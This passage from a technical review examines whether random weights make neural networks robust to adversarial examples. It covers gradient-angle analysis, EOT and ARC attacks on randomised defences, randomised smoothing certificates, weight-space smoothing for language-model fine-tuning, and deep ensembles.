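The attack therefore fails if the margin stays positive, which means:

m / (‖g‖ cos α) > ‖δ‖

If α is 90 degrees or more, the change doesn't reduce the margin, so no attack in that direction succeeds, however long it is. With several rival classes, the condition has to hold for each.

Suppose the margin is 0.5 and the gradient norm is 1. An attacker who moves in the right direction needs a change of length 0.5. If the direction is off by an angle α of 60 degrees, cos α is 0.5 and the length needed doubles to 1.0. The attacker can always find the right direction on a fixed network with linear scores, but on a random network two sets of draws almost never have exactly the same gradient, so α is almost always above zero.

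Real networks are not linear, so Däubener and Fischer assume that the gradient of each score changes at a rate of at most L and add L‖δ‖/2 to the denominator. The resulting condition is sufficient for the attack to fail, but very cautious. With L = 20, the bound in their experiment, the attack in the 60-degree example is sure to fail only if it is shorter than 0.2, compared with 1.0 under the linear condition. They checked both conditions on 100 images of clothing. As the attacks grew longer, the share of images that met the cautious condition approached zero. The linear condition predicted the actual accuracy well for short attacks.

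### What the attacker gains from more draws

An attacker can average the gradient over many draws of the weights before choosing a direction. Averaging reduces the noise, so the angle shrinks, but not to zero, because the draw used for the prediction is still random.

For example, suppose the average gradient has length 1 and each draw adds noise, also of length 1, in an unrelated direction. Independent noise vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles to each other and to the average, so the angles are easy to calculate. The margin is 0.5, and the network predicts from one draw:

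| What the attacker uses | Angle α | Length needed to fool the network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 draw | 60° | 0.71 |
| 10 draws | 48° | 0.52 |
| 100 draws | 45° | 0.50 |
| The exact average gradient | 45° | 0.50 |
| The very draw that makes the prediction | 0° | 0.35 |

Däubener and Fischer conclude that more draws can reduce the benefit of randomness but can't fully remove it. That is true of the angle, which stops at 45 degrees, but the length an attacker needs stops at 0.50, the same as against a fixed network with the average gradient. The remaining angle adds no protection over that network because a single draw also has a longer gradient (1.41 instead of 1), and the two effects cancel. In this example, random weights stop an attacker from exploiting the weaknesses of one particular draw, but an attacker who samples enough can fool the random network about as easily as the fixed one. Däubener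 and Fischer use the same cancellation to explain why the number of draws per prediction hardly affected accuracy under attack in their experiments.

They also varied the number of draws the attacker used, from 1 to 100 and in some cases 1,000. More draws made the attack stronger on every network they tested, and the cosine of the angle rose but stayed below one. This held for PGD with 100 steps as well as for the single-step attack in most of their experiments. A multi-step attacker has an advantage because each step uses new draws, so the noise partly averages out.

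Networks whose predictions varied more from draw to draw did better under attack. When the attacker used 100 draws, a network with a dropout rate of 0.6 got 47.0% of altered images right, compared with 42.8% with a rate of 0.3. A network with more noise on its input got 39.7%, and one with less got 35.9%. The largest gap was between two networks with random weights. The Bayesian network got 36.5%, and an "infinite mixture", which trains the weight distribution to fit the data without a prior, got 48.0%.

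These comparisons don't isolate the effect of unpredictability. In each pair, the more variable network also had a shorter average gradient (0.060 against 0.071 for the dropout networks). As the formula shows, a shorter gradient makes even a fixed network harder to attack.

### Gradient obfuscation

The most general objection to random defences is that they may look robust only because the attacker's gradient is too noisy to follow. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner made this case in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), counting randomness among several ways a defence can hide useful gradients without removing the adversarial examples. To overcome the noise, they used expectation over transformation (EOT), which attacks the average over many random draws, and broke several defences that had seemed strong.

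Stochastic activation pruning, the main proposal of Dhillon and colleagues, is a clear case of this view, although it randomises activations rather than weights. In each layer, it randomly keeps some activations, favouring large ones, sets the rest to zero and scales up those it keeps. It needs no retraining. Dhillon and colleagues justified it with the game-theoretic argument that a player should usually randomise when an opponent can exploit any predictable choice.

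The test used a multi-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 4 on a scale from 0 to 255. The pruned network got 76.7% of images right when the attacker used the pruned network's own gradients, averaged over ten draws per step, but only 50.8% when the attacker used gradients from the original, unpruned network. The original network got 31.0% right.

An attacker with more relevant information should not do worse. Anyone who knows the whole system can ignore the pruning and use the original network's gradient, so the robust accuracy was at most 50.8%. Dhillon and colleagues attribute the gap to attacks on the pruned network being noisy and needing a lot of computation. With 1,000 draws, computing the gradient once for 512 images took about six hours on eight GPUs.

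Zhou and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner soon reduced this defence's accuracy to 0%, using a PGD attack that averaged gradients over random draws, with a perturbation limit of about 8/255. Wang and colleagues tested PGD at the same limit and found that it succeeded every time against this defence, and also against dropout and Gaussian noise.

Randomness may still have a real benefit, but this objection means that a robustness figure for a random network is credible only if the attacker sampled the weights enough times and also tried gradients from a version without the noise.

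### Learning where to put the randomness

Adding the same noise to every weight doesn't account for how sensitive the network is to each one, so later designs learn the noise or learn several sets of weights to choose from. Many also use adversarial training, which attacks the network during training and trains it to classify the altered inputs correctly.

He, Rakin and Fan's parametric noise injection (2019) replaces each weight w with w + aη, where η is Gaussian noise and a is a trained number that sets each layer's noise strength. Training on ordinary images alone would tend to shrink a towards zero, since noise usually makes the data harder to fit. Including adversarial examples in the loss favours keeping some noise. He, Rakin and Fan found that their network's accuracy levelled off above that of a fixed network as the attacker took more steps. Däubener and Fischer suggest that the remaining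 angle could explain this. But training with noise can also make the network itself smoother, and the levelling-off doesn't show which is responsible.

Adv-BNN, which Liu, Li and colleagues proposed in 2019, applies adversarial training to variational inference. It keeps the penalty for distance from the prior and requires the weight distribution q to do well on the worst permitted change to each training input:

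minimise over q: KL(q ‖ p(θ)) + Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of E_q[−log p(y | x + δ, θ)]

The sum runs over the training examples (x, y). The resulting distribution over weights has been trained against attacks. A later section discusses whether Bayesian networks resist attack without such training.

Wang and colleagues' hierarchical random switching divides the network into blocks and trains several versions of each block, called channels. For every query, it picks one channel at random in each block, rather than adding noise to the weights. Two blocks with 30 channels each give 900 possible networks. Each query runs only one of them, but the computer has to store all 30 versions of each block.

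The method trains the network one block at a time. It first trains complete networks from different random starts and keeps their first blocks as channels. It then trains channels for the second block while the first block switches at random, so each new channel learns to work with every channel before it. Wang and colleagues argue that this leaves no central network for the attacker to use, unlike Gaussian noise, where the noise-free weights are a good stand-in for every draw. When they tested switching, an attack on one fixed path did worse than an attack on the changing network.

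They report that PGD succeeded against the 30-by-30 version in 51.1% of cases at a limit of 8/255, while accuracy on unaltered images fell by only 0.48 percentage points. They also found that attacks failed more often against defences whose input gradient varied more between draws, which fits the geometric account.

However, more switching lowers accuracy on unaltered images. With five channels per block, going from one block to three reduced the success rate of a related attack from 85.5% to 65.9%, but accuracy dropped from 78.8% to 74.9%.

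The tests probably overstate the protection. All the attacks had to produce a particular wrong class, which is harder than producing any wrong class. The EOT attack averaged over ten draws, while the largest version has 900 paths. Wang and colleagues saw no significant gain from more draws, but later work on mixtures found that averaging gradients can itself be a poor way to attack a finite set of networks.

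Ma, Dong and Xu (2023) return to noise on the weights in *Adversarial Robustness through Random Weight Sampling*. They train the distribution of the random weights together with the rest of the network and keep the distribution's parameters between two bounds. The lower bound keeps the gradients of different draws from becoming too similar, which in the geometric account keeps α large. The upper bound limits how much the random weights can distort predictions on unaltered inputs.

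*Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion* (2023) reports that adversarial training over random weights gives better accuracy than the best earlier methods, both on unaltered images and under attack. It relates this improvement to the shape of the loss. Averaging a loss over small weight noise of variance σ² adds roughly σ²/2 times the loss's total curvature, so the training favours flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely change the loss. This advantage would not depend on the weights being unpredictable to an attacker, so a network with fixed weights could share it. The 2026 hybrid network from the first section combined internal randomness with a certificate.

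### The game argument for mixtures

Pinot and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to randomise. They treat defence as a zero-sum game in which the defender chooses a classifier and the attacker chooses how to move each input within a fixed limit.

If the defender picks one fixed classifier, the attacker's best response is to push inputs near the boundary across it. A strip on one side of the boundary then contains no inputs of its original class, so the defender does better by giving that strip the other label. But this new classifier has a new boundary, which calls for a different attack. Pinot and colleagues prove that no fixed classifier and fixed attack are each the best response to the other.

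Their second theorem says that for any fixed classifier h₁, some random mixture has a lower expected error when each faces its own worst attack. One such mixture uses h₁ for most queries and h₂, the classifier that performs best against the best attack on h₁, for a small share. That attack fails whenever h₂ answers. The mixture is also exposed to attacks on h₂, but these succeed only on h₂'s share of queries.

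They illustrate this with a diagram of points from two classes. The attacker can push eight points across the original boundary. Adversarial training moves the boundary, which prevents five of these attacks but makes four new ones possible, so seven are possible in total. The mixture uses each classifier half the time. Two of the original attacks still always work, while the other six and three new ones work half the time. The expected number of successful attacks is 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5.

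The proof assumes two classes and an attacker who knows the mixture but not which classifier will be used. It also assumes a fixed attack, although Dbouk and Shanbhag note that later work by Meunier and colleagues (2021) removed the restrictions on the attack strategy. The attacker incurs a small penalty λ for each input moved, or for the distance moved. Without a penalty, an attacker might move inputs even when this achieves nothing, and the game can then have a trivial equilibrium.

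The penalty also restricts the mixture. When the penalty applies to each input moved, the theorem requires the mixture to use h₁ for more than a share 1 − λ of queries. If λ is 0.01, it uses h₂ for fewer than 1% of them. The theorem doesn't give the size of the improvement, which Pinot and colleagues note depends on the classifier and the data.

### Did the experimental gain survive?

To test the idea on real images, Pinot and colleagues adversarially trained one network, then trained a second on adversarial examples against the first. Their mixture used the first network for 80% of queries and the second for 20%. They attacked the mixture with 100 steps of PGD on the expected loss, which they could compute exactly because there were only two networks.

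On CIFAR-10, under attacks limited to 8/255, the mixture's accuracy was 0.55, compared with 0.42 for a single adversarially trained network. On unaltered images it was slightly worse, 0.80 versus 0.83. The gain under attack was similar on CIFAR-100, 0.40 versus 0.26.

These figures did not hold up. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that following the gradient of the expected loss can miss adversarial examples. For linear classifiers, this gradient is a weighted sum of the members' gradients, so the attacker targets an in-between classifier that may not belong to the ensemble.

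Suppose two linear classifiers each answer half the queries. Each has a margin of 0.5 and a gradient norm of 1, and their weakest directions are 120 degrees apart. The average gradient is at 60 degrees to each, so an attack along it needs a length of 1.0 to fool either classifier, as in the earlier example. If attacks are limited to a length of 0.8, this attack fails and the mixture appears 100% accurate. But a change of just over 0.5 in either classifier's weakest direction fools that classifier, so the true accuracy under attack is 50%.

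Dbouk and Shanbhag therefore designed an attack called ARC. For linear classifiers, it goes through the members one at a time, starting with the one the mixture uses most often. At each step, it adjusts the current change to make that member misclassify the input, and keeps the adjustment only if the mixture's expected accuracy doesn't rise. They prove that, in this linear case, ARC always finds an adversarial example if one exists within the limit and all members classify the original input correctly.

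They used a version of ARC for deep networks to attack mixtures built with Pinot and colleagues' method, in five network architectures on CIFAR-10. The mixtures looked about 15 percentage points more robust than a single adversarially trained network under the older attack, but under ARC they were less robust than that network in all five architectures.

Pinot and colleagues' figures also suggest that their attack was too weak. An attacker could ignore the second network and attack only the adversarially trained one, which would get 42% of images right if it is as robust as the one in their comparison. Even if the second network gets every image right, the mixture's accuracy would be 0.8 × 42% + 20% = 53.6%, below the reported 55%. For changes with an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.8, the same calculation gives at most 48%, against a reported 53%.

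This experiment's failure doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem concerns exact best responses, which nobody can compute for a deep network. Dbouk and Shanbhag later worked out when mixtures can help and by how much. Their results are part of the case for fixed weights.

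## Third view: noise is useful when it yields a proof

Every robustness figure in the previous section was measured against a particular attack, and several fell when someone found a better one. Researchers who hold the third view avoid this problem by averaging over the noise, which gives a fixed function, and then proving how that function behaves near a given input. The defence doesn't rely on unpredictability, because the proof holds even if the attacker knows the function completely. The best-known proof is for noise added to the input. Noise on the weights is harder to use, and it sometimes protects against something other than changes to the input.

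### Randomised smoothing

Start with any classifier f, called the base classifier. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the input, runs f on many noisy copies and returns the class that f picks most often. The result is a new classifier g:

g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + η) = c), where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

Let p₁ be the probability of the top class and p₂ that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g returns the same class after any change to x with an ℓ2 norm below:

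R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so it converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Suppose σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, which gives R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, this radius covers a change of 0.64 to one number in the image, or of 0.064 to each of 100 numbers. It doesn't cover the 8/255 shift from the first section, which has an ℓ2 norm of 1.7.

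More noise increases R directly but makes images harder to classify, which lowers p₁. A later section discusses the resulting loss of accuracy. Earlier proofs gave smaller radii for the same method. The first, by Lecuyer and colleagues, used ideas from differential privacy.

The theorem assumes nothing about f, so the base classifier can be a network of any size or design. Most other certification methods have to analyse a network's layers, and in 2019 none of them worked on networks large enough for ImageNet, a set of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes. Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. The base classifier can even have random weights, but the proof would still come from the noise on the input, and the weights would matter only through their effect on p₁ and p₂.

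The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. On a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 194, about 300 times the certified radius of 0.64. But the proof depends only on the noise in the direction of the attacker's change, and in any direction the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, however many pixels there are. The total length matters for training, because a network that has seen only clean images will often misclassify noisy ones. Cohen and colleagues therefore train the base classifier on noisy images.

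### Why the radius holds

Take the case of two classes, A and B. All we know about f is that it returns A on at least a share p of the noisy copies of x. The attacker moves the input to x + δ. The proof looks for the worst classifier that fits what we know:

1. Consider the region of inputs where f returns A. Noise around x lands in this region with probability at least p. The worst region is the one that noise around x + δ is least likely to hit.
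2. At any point z, divide the density of the noise around x + δ by the density of the noise around x. The ratio is exp(δᵀ(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²)), which depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ.
3. The worst region contains the points with the lowest ratios. If a region included high-ratio points and left out low-ratio ones, swapping them could lower the probability of A around x + δ without changing it around x. (The Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics uses the same reasoning to find the best test between two hypotheses.) The worst region is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary, at right angles to δ and at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x.
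4. The attacker's move brings the input closer to this boundary by ‖δ‖. The probability of A is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, a change of length 0.5 leaves A with at least 61% of the vote. The guaranteed share falls to 50% at a length of 0.64 and to 38% at 0.8, where B could win.

With more classes, the same argument shows that the runner-up's probability can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) + ‖δ‖/σ). R is the value of ‖δ‖ at which this upper limit equals the lower limit for the top class. If p₂ in the example were 0.05 because several classes shared the remaining votes, R would be 0.73.

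Cohen and colleagues also proved that R is the largest radius anyone can certify from p₁ and p₂ alone. The worst-case classifier in the argument has exactly these probabilities, and its answer changes just beyond R.

For a linear classifier, the certificate is exact. With its weight fixed at 1 and input noise of 0.25, the one-weight network classifies noisy copies of x = 2 as A with probability Φ(4), so R = 0.25 × 4 = 1, the true distance to the boundary. The Lipschitz certificate in the first section, which used noise on the weight, covered only 0.27 of that distance. For a real network, g may stay constant well beyond R.

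Randomised smoothing can also have a Lipschitz certificate. Salman and colleagues showed in 2019 that the averaged score of each class has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/(σ√(2π)), which is 0.80 when σ = 0.5. With a margin of 0.8, the rule from the first section gives a radius of 0.50. The Neyman–Pearson argument gives a radius of 0.64 because it uses the fact that a score can change at the maximum rate only when it is near 50%.

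### Prediction, certification and abstention

Cohen and colleagues estimate p₁ by sampling, with separate procedures for prediction and certification.

To predict, the procedure runs the base classifier on n noisy copies of the input and compares the votes for the two leading classes. It abstains if a statistical test can't rule out a tie. The parameter α limits the probability of returning a class other than g's true answer. With α = 0.001 and 100 votes split between two classes, the leading class needs at least 67 votes for the procedure to return an answer.

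Certification takes more copies:

1. Run the base classifier on a small number of noisy copies, such as 100, and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Run it on a much larger fresh set, such as 100,000, and count the votes for the candidate. The copies have to be fresh because a class that won the first vote partly by luck would have an inflated count there.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p₁, which is correct with probability at least 1 − α.
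4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

If the candidate class gets 90,000 of 100,000 votes and α is 0.001, the lower bound on p₁ is 0.897. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.63, slightly less than the 0.64 that an exact p₁ of 0.9 would give. The procedure treats all the remaining votes as votes for a single other class, which is conservative when there are many classes.

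These certificates therefore have a small chance of being wrong. With α = 0.001, up to one run in a thousand may return a radius that is too large.

The certificate also applies to g, the majority vote over infinitely many noisy copies, whereas a user gets the vote of a finite number. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit the difference. A change slightly shorter than R may bring the vote so close to 50–50 that the prediction procedure usually abstains. They suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the top class keeps a clear lead. In the example, A keeps at least 61% of the vote for changes up to a length of 0.5. Their classifier also abstained on 12% of unaltered ImageNet images, with σ = 0.25 and 100 copies per prediction.

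A prediction from a single noisy copy has no such certificate. When p₁ is 0.9, the classifier mislabels one noisy copy in ten, even if nobody has altered the image.

### Noise anywhere in the network

For single draws, one can instead limit how much an attack raises the probability of error. *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2019) does this for noise at any layer of the network by comparing the distributions of that layer's noisy output for x and x + δ. If the two are close, the final answers must also have similar distributions, because the later layers only process that output, and processing can't make two distributions easier to tell apart (the data processing inequality).

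The bound thus depends only on the layers before the noise. Suppose these layers can turn a permitted change to the input into a change of at most Δ in their output. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the KL divergence between the two distributions is at most Δ²/(2σ²). With noise on the input itself, Δ is simply the size of the attack. (The general theorem uses the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes the KL divergence.)

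Let M(x) be the distribution of the network's answers for x, and let ε be an upper limit on the divergence between M(x) and M(x + δ) for every permitted δ. The risk is the probability that a single-draw prediction is wrong, averaged over inputs. The theorem states:

risk under attack − risk ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) · E[e^(−H(M(x)))]

H is the entropy from the second section, here with natural logarithms. The bound comes from comparing one answer drawn for x with another drawn independently for x + δ. The attack can't raise the probability of error by more than the probability that these two answers differ. They agree with probability Σ M(x)ₖ M(x + δ)ₖ, summed over the classes k, which is at least e^(−ε − H(M(x))) by Jensen's inequality.

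The entropy term weakens the bound when the network's answers are noisy. If the noise is so strong that all K classes are equally likely, ε is zero, but the network is only guessing and e^(−H) is 1/K. Even moderate entropy makes the bound loose. For an input whose answers split 90–10, e^(−H) is 0.72, so the bound allows the error to rise by 28 percentage points even when ε is zero and the attack has no effect. The bound is this loose because two independent draws can give different answers without any attack.

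Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, add a bound without an entropy term. It uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If this distance is at most ε, the attack raises the risk by at most ε. For Gaussian noise on the input and an attack of ℓ2 size a, the distance is at most:

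2Φ(a/(2σ)) − 1

Which bound is smaller depends on how often the draws agree. With a = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, the total variation bound allows a rise of 8 percentage points. The entropy bound allows 29 points for an input whose draws split 90–10, but only 2 points if the draws almost always agree. Pinot and colleagues use the smaller of the two.

In an experiment on CIFAR-10, a network with noise added to its input classified over 82% of unaltered images correctly. The bounds guarantee that it classifies at least 45% correctly under any attack with an ℓ2 norm of 0.5. Pixel values in the experiment run from −1 to 1, so that norm corresponds to 0.25 on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

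In the 2019 experiments, a network with noise of standard deviation 0.5 classified 58.7% of images correctly under a PGD attack that averaged gradients over 80 draws of the noise, compared with 45.6% for an adversarially trained network. Pinot and colleagues concede that averaging over many more draws would weaken this result, but add that accuracy could never fall below their theoretical bound. That is true, but the bound is too loose to be useful here. The attack could shift each of the image's 3,072 numbers by up to 0.06, giving an ℓ2 norm of up to 3.3. At that size, the total variation bound allows accuracy to drop by more than 99 percentage points, and the entropy bound is no better.

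The total variation distance also gives a certificate for the averaged prediction. As with the Lipschitz certificate, a prediction with a margin above 2ε is safe if no class probability can move by more than ε. For input noise, this certificate is weaker than the Neyman–Pearson certificate. With σ = 0.5 and a margin of 0.8, it gives a radius of 0.52 instead of 0.64. But the total variation certificate works for any source of noise for which the distance can be bounded.

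### Noise on the first layer's weights

Pinot and colleagues add noise to the numbers passing through the network, not to its weights. This report's own calculation, below, applies their results to random weights in the first layer.

Suppose the first layer is dense, which means that each of its outputs has a separate weight for every number in the input. Its weights are W + Z, where W is fixed and each entry of Z is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. For an input x, the layer computes:

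(W + Z)x = Wx + Zx

Each entry of Zx is a sum of independent Gaussian terms, one for each entry of x, so it is Gaussian with variance σ²‖x‖². Each output uses its own row of Z, so the noise is independent across outputs. The random weights therefore have the same effect as using fixed weights W and adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ‖x‖ to each output.

If the attacker changes x to x + δ, the mean output shifts by Wδ and the size of the noise becomes σ‖x + δ‖. Suppose for now that the change leaves the length of the input the same. The two output distributions then differ only in their means, and the total variation distance between them is:

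2Φ(‖Wδ‖/(2σ‖x‖)) − 1

If σ‖x‖ = 1 and ‖Wδ‖ = 0.2, the distance is 2Φ(0.1) − 1, or about 0.08. By the data processing inequality, no class probability can change by more than this, so the averaged prediction can't change if its margin is above 0.16. Independent noise on the weights of later layers wouldn't alter this result, since it is only further processing.

The smoothing theorem also applies here, with the first layer's output in place of the noisy input, and it gives a stronger guarantee than the total variation bound when the margin is large. If p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the averaged prediction is guaranteed not to change as long as ‖Wδ‖ is below 1.28, compared with 1.05 under the total variation bound.

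The assumption about length is a serious restriction. The one-weight network can never satisfy it, because any change from one positive number to another changes the length. In larger networks, a small change in length can matter more than the shift in the mean, since many outputs together give a precise measurement of the noise's size. If the layer has 512 outputs and the attack makes the input 1% longer, the change in noise size adds 0.051 to the KL divergence, while the shift of 0.2 in the mean adds only 0.02. Pinsker's inequality, which limits the total variation distance to √(KL/2), then guarantees that class probabilities move by at most 0.19. A designer could avoid this problem by rescaling every input to the same length before the first layer.

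Rescaling doesn't help with convolutional layers, which are common at the start of image networks. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across the image and uses the same weights at every position. On a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, a 3 by 3 filter has 27 weights and usually produces 1,024 outputs. Noise on the 27 weights can't produce independent noise on the 1,024 outputs, because for a given image the filter's possible outputs lie in a space of at most 27 dimensions, which depends on the image's patches.

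Changing the image generally tilts this space, so the possible outputs for x and x + δ barely overlap. The total variation distance is then 1, its maximum, and the bound is useless. The network may still be robust, because the difference may not affect later layers, but this argument can't prove it. Adding independent noise to the layer's outputs, as Pinot and colleagues do, would avoid the problem.

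### Noise on all the weights

The Neyman–Pearson argument works for any vector with Gaussian noise, so one could apply it to all the weights θ instead of the input. The certificate would then cover changes to the weights, such as those from further training, but not changes to the input, which the proof holds fixed.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, use weight-space smoothing in this way. They study fine-tuning, which can damage a language model's existing abilities or its safety training. Let s be the original model's average score on a benchmark, from 0 to 1, when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ disturbs all its weights. If fine-tuning moves the weights from θ₀ to θ₁, the average score with the same noise is at least:

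Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − ‖θ₁ − θ₀‖/σ)

This is the expression from step 4 of the smoothing proof, with the distance between the two sets of weights in place of ‖δ‖. The expression is useful only if the model works well with noisy weights, and Chen and colleagues found that large language models often do. They describe a "basin" around the trained weights, within which random noise hardly affects performance. For Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, the coding score was 0.88 without noise, 0.86 with noise of standard deviation 0.0015, 0.80 at 0.003, and zero at 0.006. Larger models had wider basins.

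The guarantee, however, covers only tiny changes to the weights. With σ = 0.003, the model's average safety score was at least 0.9 on AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. For that score, the formula guarantees 0.5 or more only if fine-tuning moves the weights by less than 0.0038. The noise moves them by roughly 251, about 65,000 times as far. The ratio is much larger than in the image example because the model has far more weights than the image has pixels.

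Chen and colleagues measured the distance between seven pairs of models, most of them before and after fine-tuning. The smallest was 0.071, from fine-tuning on AdvBench, and fine-tuning on a general instruction set moved the weights by 0.25 or 3.1, depending on the learning rate. None of these is within the guarantee. (An appendix gives σ as 0.03 instead of 0.003, but even that would extend the limit only to 0.038.)

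The paper acknowledges that ordinary fine-tuning falls outside the guaranteed region, but argues that it is usually harmless because it rarely follows the most damaging direction. The paper's own search for that direction found one in which a very small step destroyed all the abilities tested. The guarantee also assumes that noise is still added to the weights after fine-tuning, but someone who controls the weights can leave it out.

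Their evidence for training with weight noise comes from an experiment on two small language models, one trained with noise on its weights and one without. After both were fine-tuned, the loss on the original kind of text had risen from 2.97 to 3.37 for the model trained with noise and from 2.94 to 3.49 for the other. Noise during training reduced forgetting in this test, although the certificate can't explain why.

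One can try to turn a weight certificate into an input certificate by finding a weight change with the same effect as the attack. In a dense first layer, changing the input by δ has the same effect on the mean output as changing the weights by a matrix D with Dx = Wδ. The smallest such matrix has size ‖Wδ‖/‖x‖. With p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the weight certificate has a radius of 1.28σ, so it would cover ‖Wδ‖ up to 1.28σ‖x‖. This is the same limit as in the first-layer calculation, and it needs the same assumption that the input's length stays the same. Otherwise the match is not exact, because the noise Z also multiplies the altered input.

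In a language model, the first layer is a table that gives each token its own list of numbers, called an embedding. Chen and colleagues treat replacing one token with another as a change to this table, and call the resulting analysis heuristic. One difficulty is that repeated tokens share the same noise, much like the positions of a convolutional filter. If an attacker replaces a word with one that already occurs in the prompt, noise that was independent becomes identical, and the simple bound no longer applies.

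Even as an approximation, the method covers few attacks. Chen and colleagues found that only a small fraction of token substitutions had a negligible effect, typically those between tokens with nearly identical embeddings, such as "hi" with and without a leading space. They exclude attacks that change how the text splits into tokens, such as random capitalization.

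## Fourth view: fixed weights can do the same work

Sceptics share the aims of the first three views but doubt that a network needs random weights to achieve them. Some of their alternatives use randomness only during training, others draw random values once and keep them fixed, and the last uses no randomness.

### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble pools M networks whose different random starts usually lead to different solutions. Its prediction is the plain average of their outputs:

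p(y | x) = (1/M) Σ p(y | x, θₘ)

*Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (2025) points out that this equal weighting treats every solution as equally probable. The original method also used adversarial training to smooth the outputs (*A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning*, 2024), but this step is optional.

A trained ensemble has fixed weights, but its members can disagree, so the formulas that separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty still work with members in place of random draws of the weights. An ensemble of five needs five runs per prediction, the same as five draws, but it also requires training and storing five complete networks.

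Averaging also lowers the loss. Suppose two members give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. Their losses, measured as −ln p, are 0.11 and 1.20, which average 0.65. The ensemble gives the correct class a probability of 0.6, for a loss of 0.51. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a paper on forecasting El Niño, explains that when the loss is convex, Jensen's inequality guarantees that the ensemble's loss is never above its members' average. The ensemble can still do worse than its best member, as it does here, although in practice ensembles tend to beat all their members. The guarantee also covers averages over random weights, so it isn't an argument for fixed weights.

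### Are ensembles Bayesian?

If a deep ensemble approximates Bayesian averaging, its success supports the first view as much as the sceptics'. Hoffmann and Elster (2021), in *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, note that ensembles were first proposed without a Bayesian justification and that several papers explicitly classed them as non-Bayesian. They argue that an ensemble does approximate the posterior, replacing it with single points at some of its peaks. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* objects to strict tests of what counts as Bayesian, arguing that the aim is a good average over weights and that this doesn't require accurate samples from the posterior.

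The main objection is that training doesn't reach solutions in proportion to their posterior probability. In the one-weight network with two training examples, every weight between 0.5 and 2 fits the data, and the Bayesian probability of A at x = 1 is 67%. If an ensemble is trained from starting weights spread evenly between 0 and 4, and each weight moves only until it fits the data, a weight that starts at 3 ends at 2, while one that starts at 1.3 doesn't move. Every weight that starts above 1 ends above 1, so 75% of the members answer A, and adding more members won't bring this figure closer to 67%.

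*Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021) points out that ordinary ensembles don't necessarily sample from the right distribution. Langevin methods sample from it by adding noise at each training step, and ordinary ensembles leave out this noise.

*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) defends ensembles differently, arguing that they are exactly Bayesian if one learns the prior from the data. The learned prior gives equal probability to each of the M trained solutions and none to any other weights. If all M fit the training data equally well, Bayes' rule multiplies each one's probability by the same likelihood, so the posterior equals the prior and the ensemble's average is the exact Bayesian prediction. The paper acknowledges the objection that this prior makes Bayesian inference trivial, because the data were already used to choose it and updating on them again changes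 nothing.

In practice, a closer approximation to the posterior doesn't necessarily give better predictions. According to *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, deep ensembles outperform variational inference even though they don't converge to the posterior with infinitely many members. Ensembles with theoretical guarantees of convergence don't outperform ordinary ones.

### How much of the network has to be random?

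More moderate sceptics accept some random weights but see no reason to randomise them all. Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues take this position in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* When people randomise only part of a network, they usually do so to save computation and regard it as second best. Sharma and colleagues question whether randomising every weight is better even in principle.

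Their theorem builds on the known result that, for any distribution of outputs that depends on x, some fixed function of x and independent Gaussian noise η produces outputs with that distribution. Suppose y is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and x. Then y = xΦ(η) has this distribution, because Φ(η) is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A wide enough network with fixed weights can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range, so it can approximate xΦ(η) if it receives x and η. One unit with a random bias (a constant that the unit adds to its input) can supply η.

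Sharma and colleagues prove that n random biases are enough for a network with n outputs to match any conditional distribution as closely as one likes, provided that a continuous function like xΦ(η) exists for that distribution.

The position of the noise matters. If only the last layer has Gaussian weights, a predicted number always has a Gaussian distribution, so the network can't reproduce the even spread in the example. The proof also needs some units without noise, so that x still reaches later layers. In the one-weight network, later layers would receive only the product θx, which could come from many combinations of θ and x. Classification is simpler, because a fixed network can output the class probabilities directly.

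The theorem covers the functions a partly random network can represent, but training may not find them. A Bayesian can also reply that the right probabilities are not enough, because they don't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

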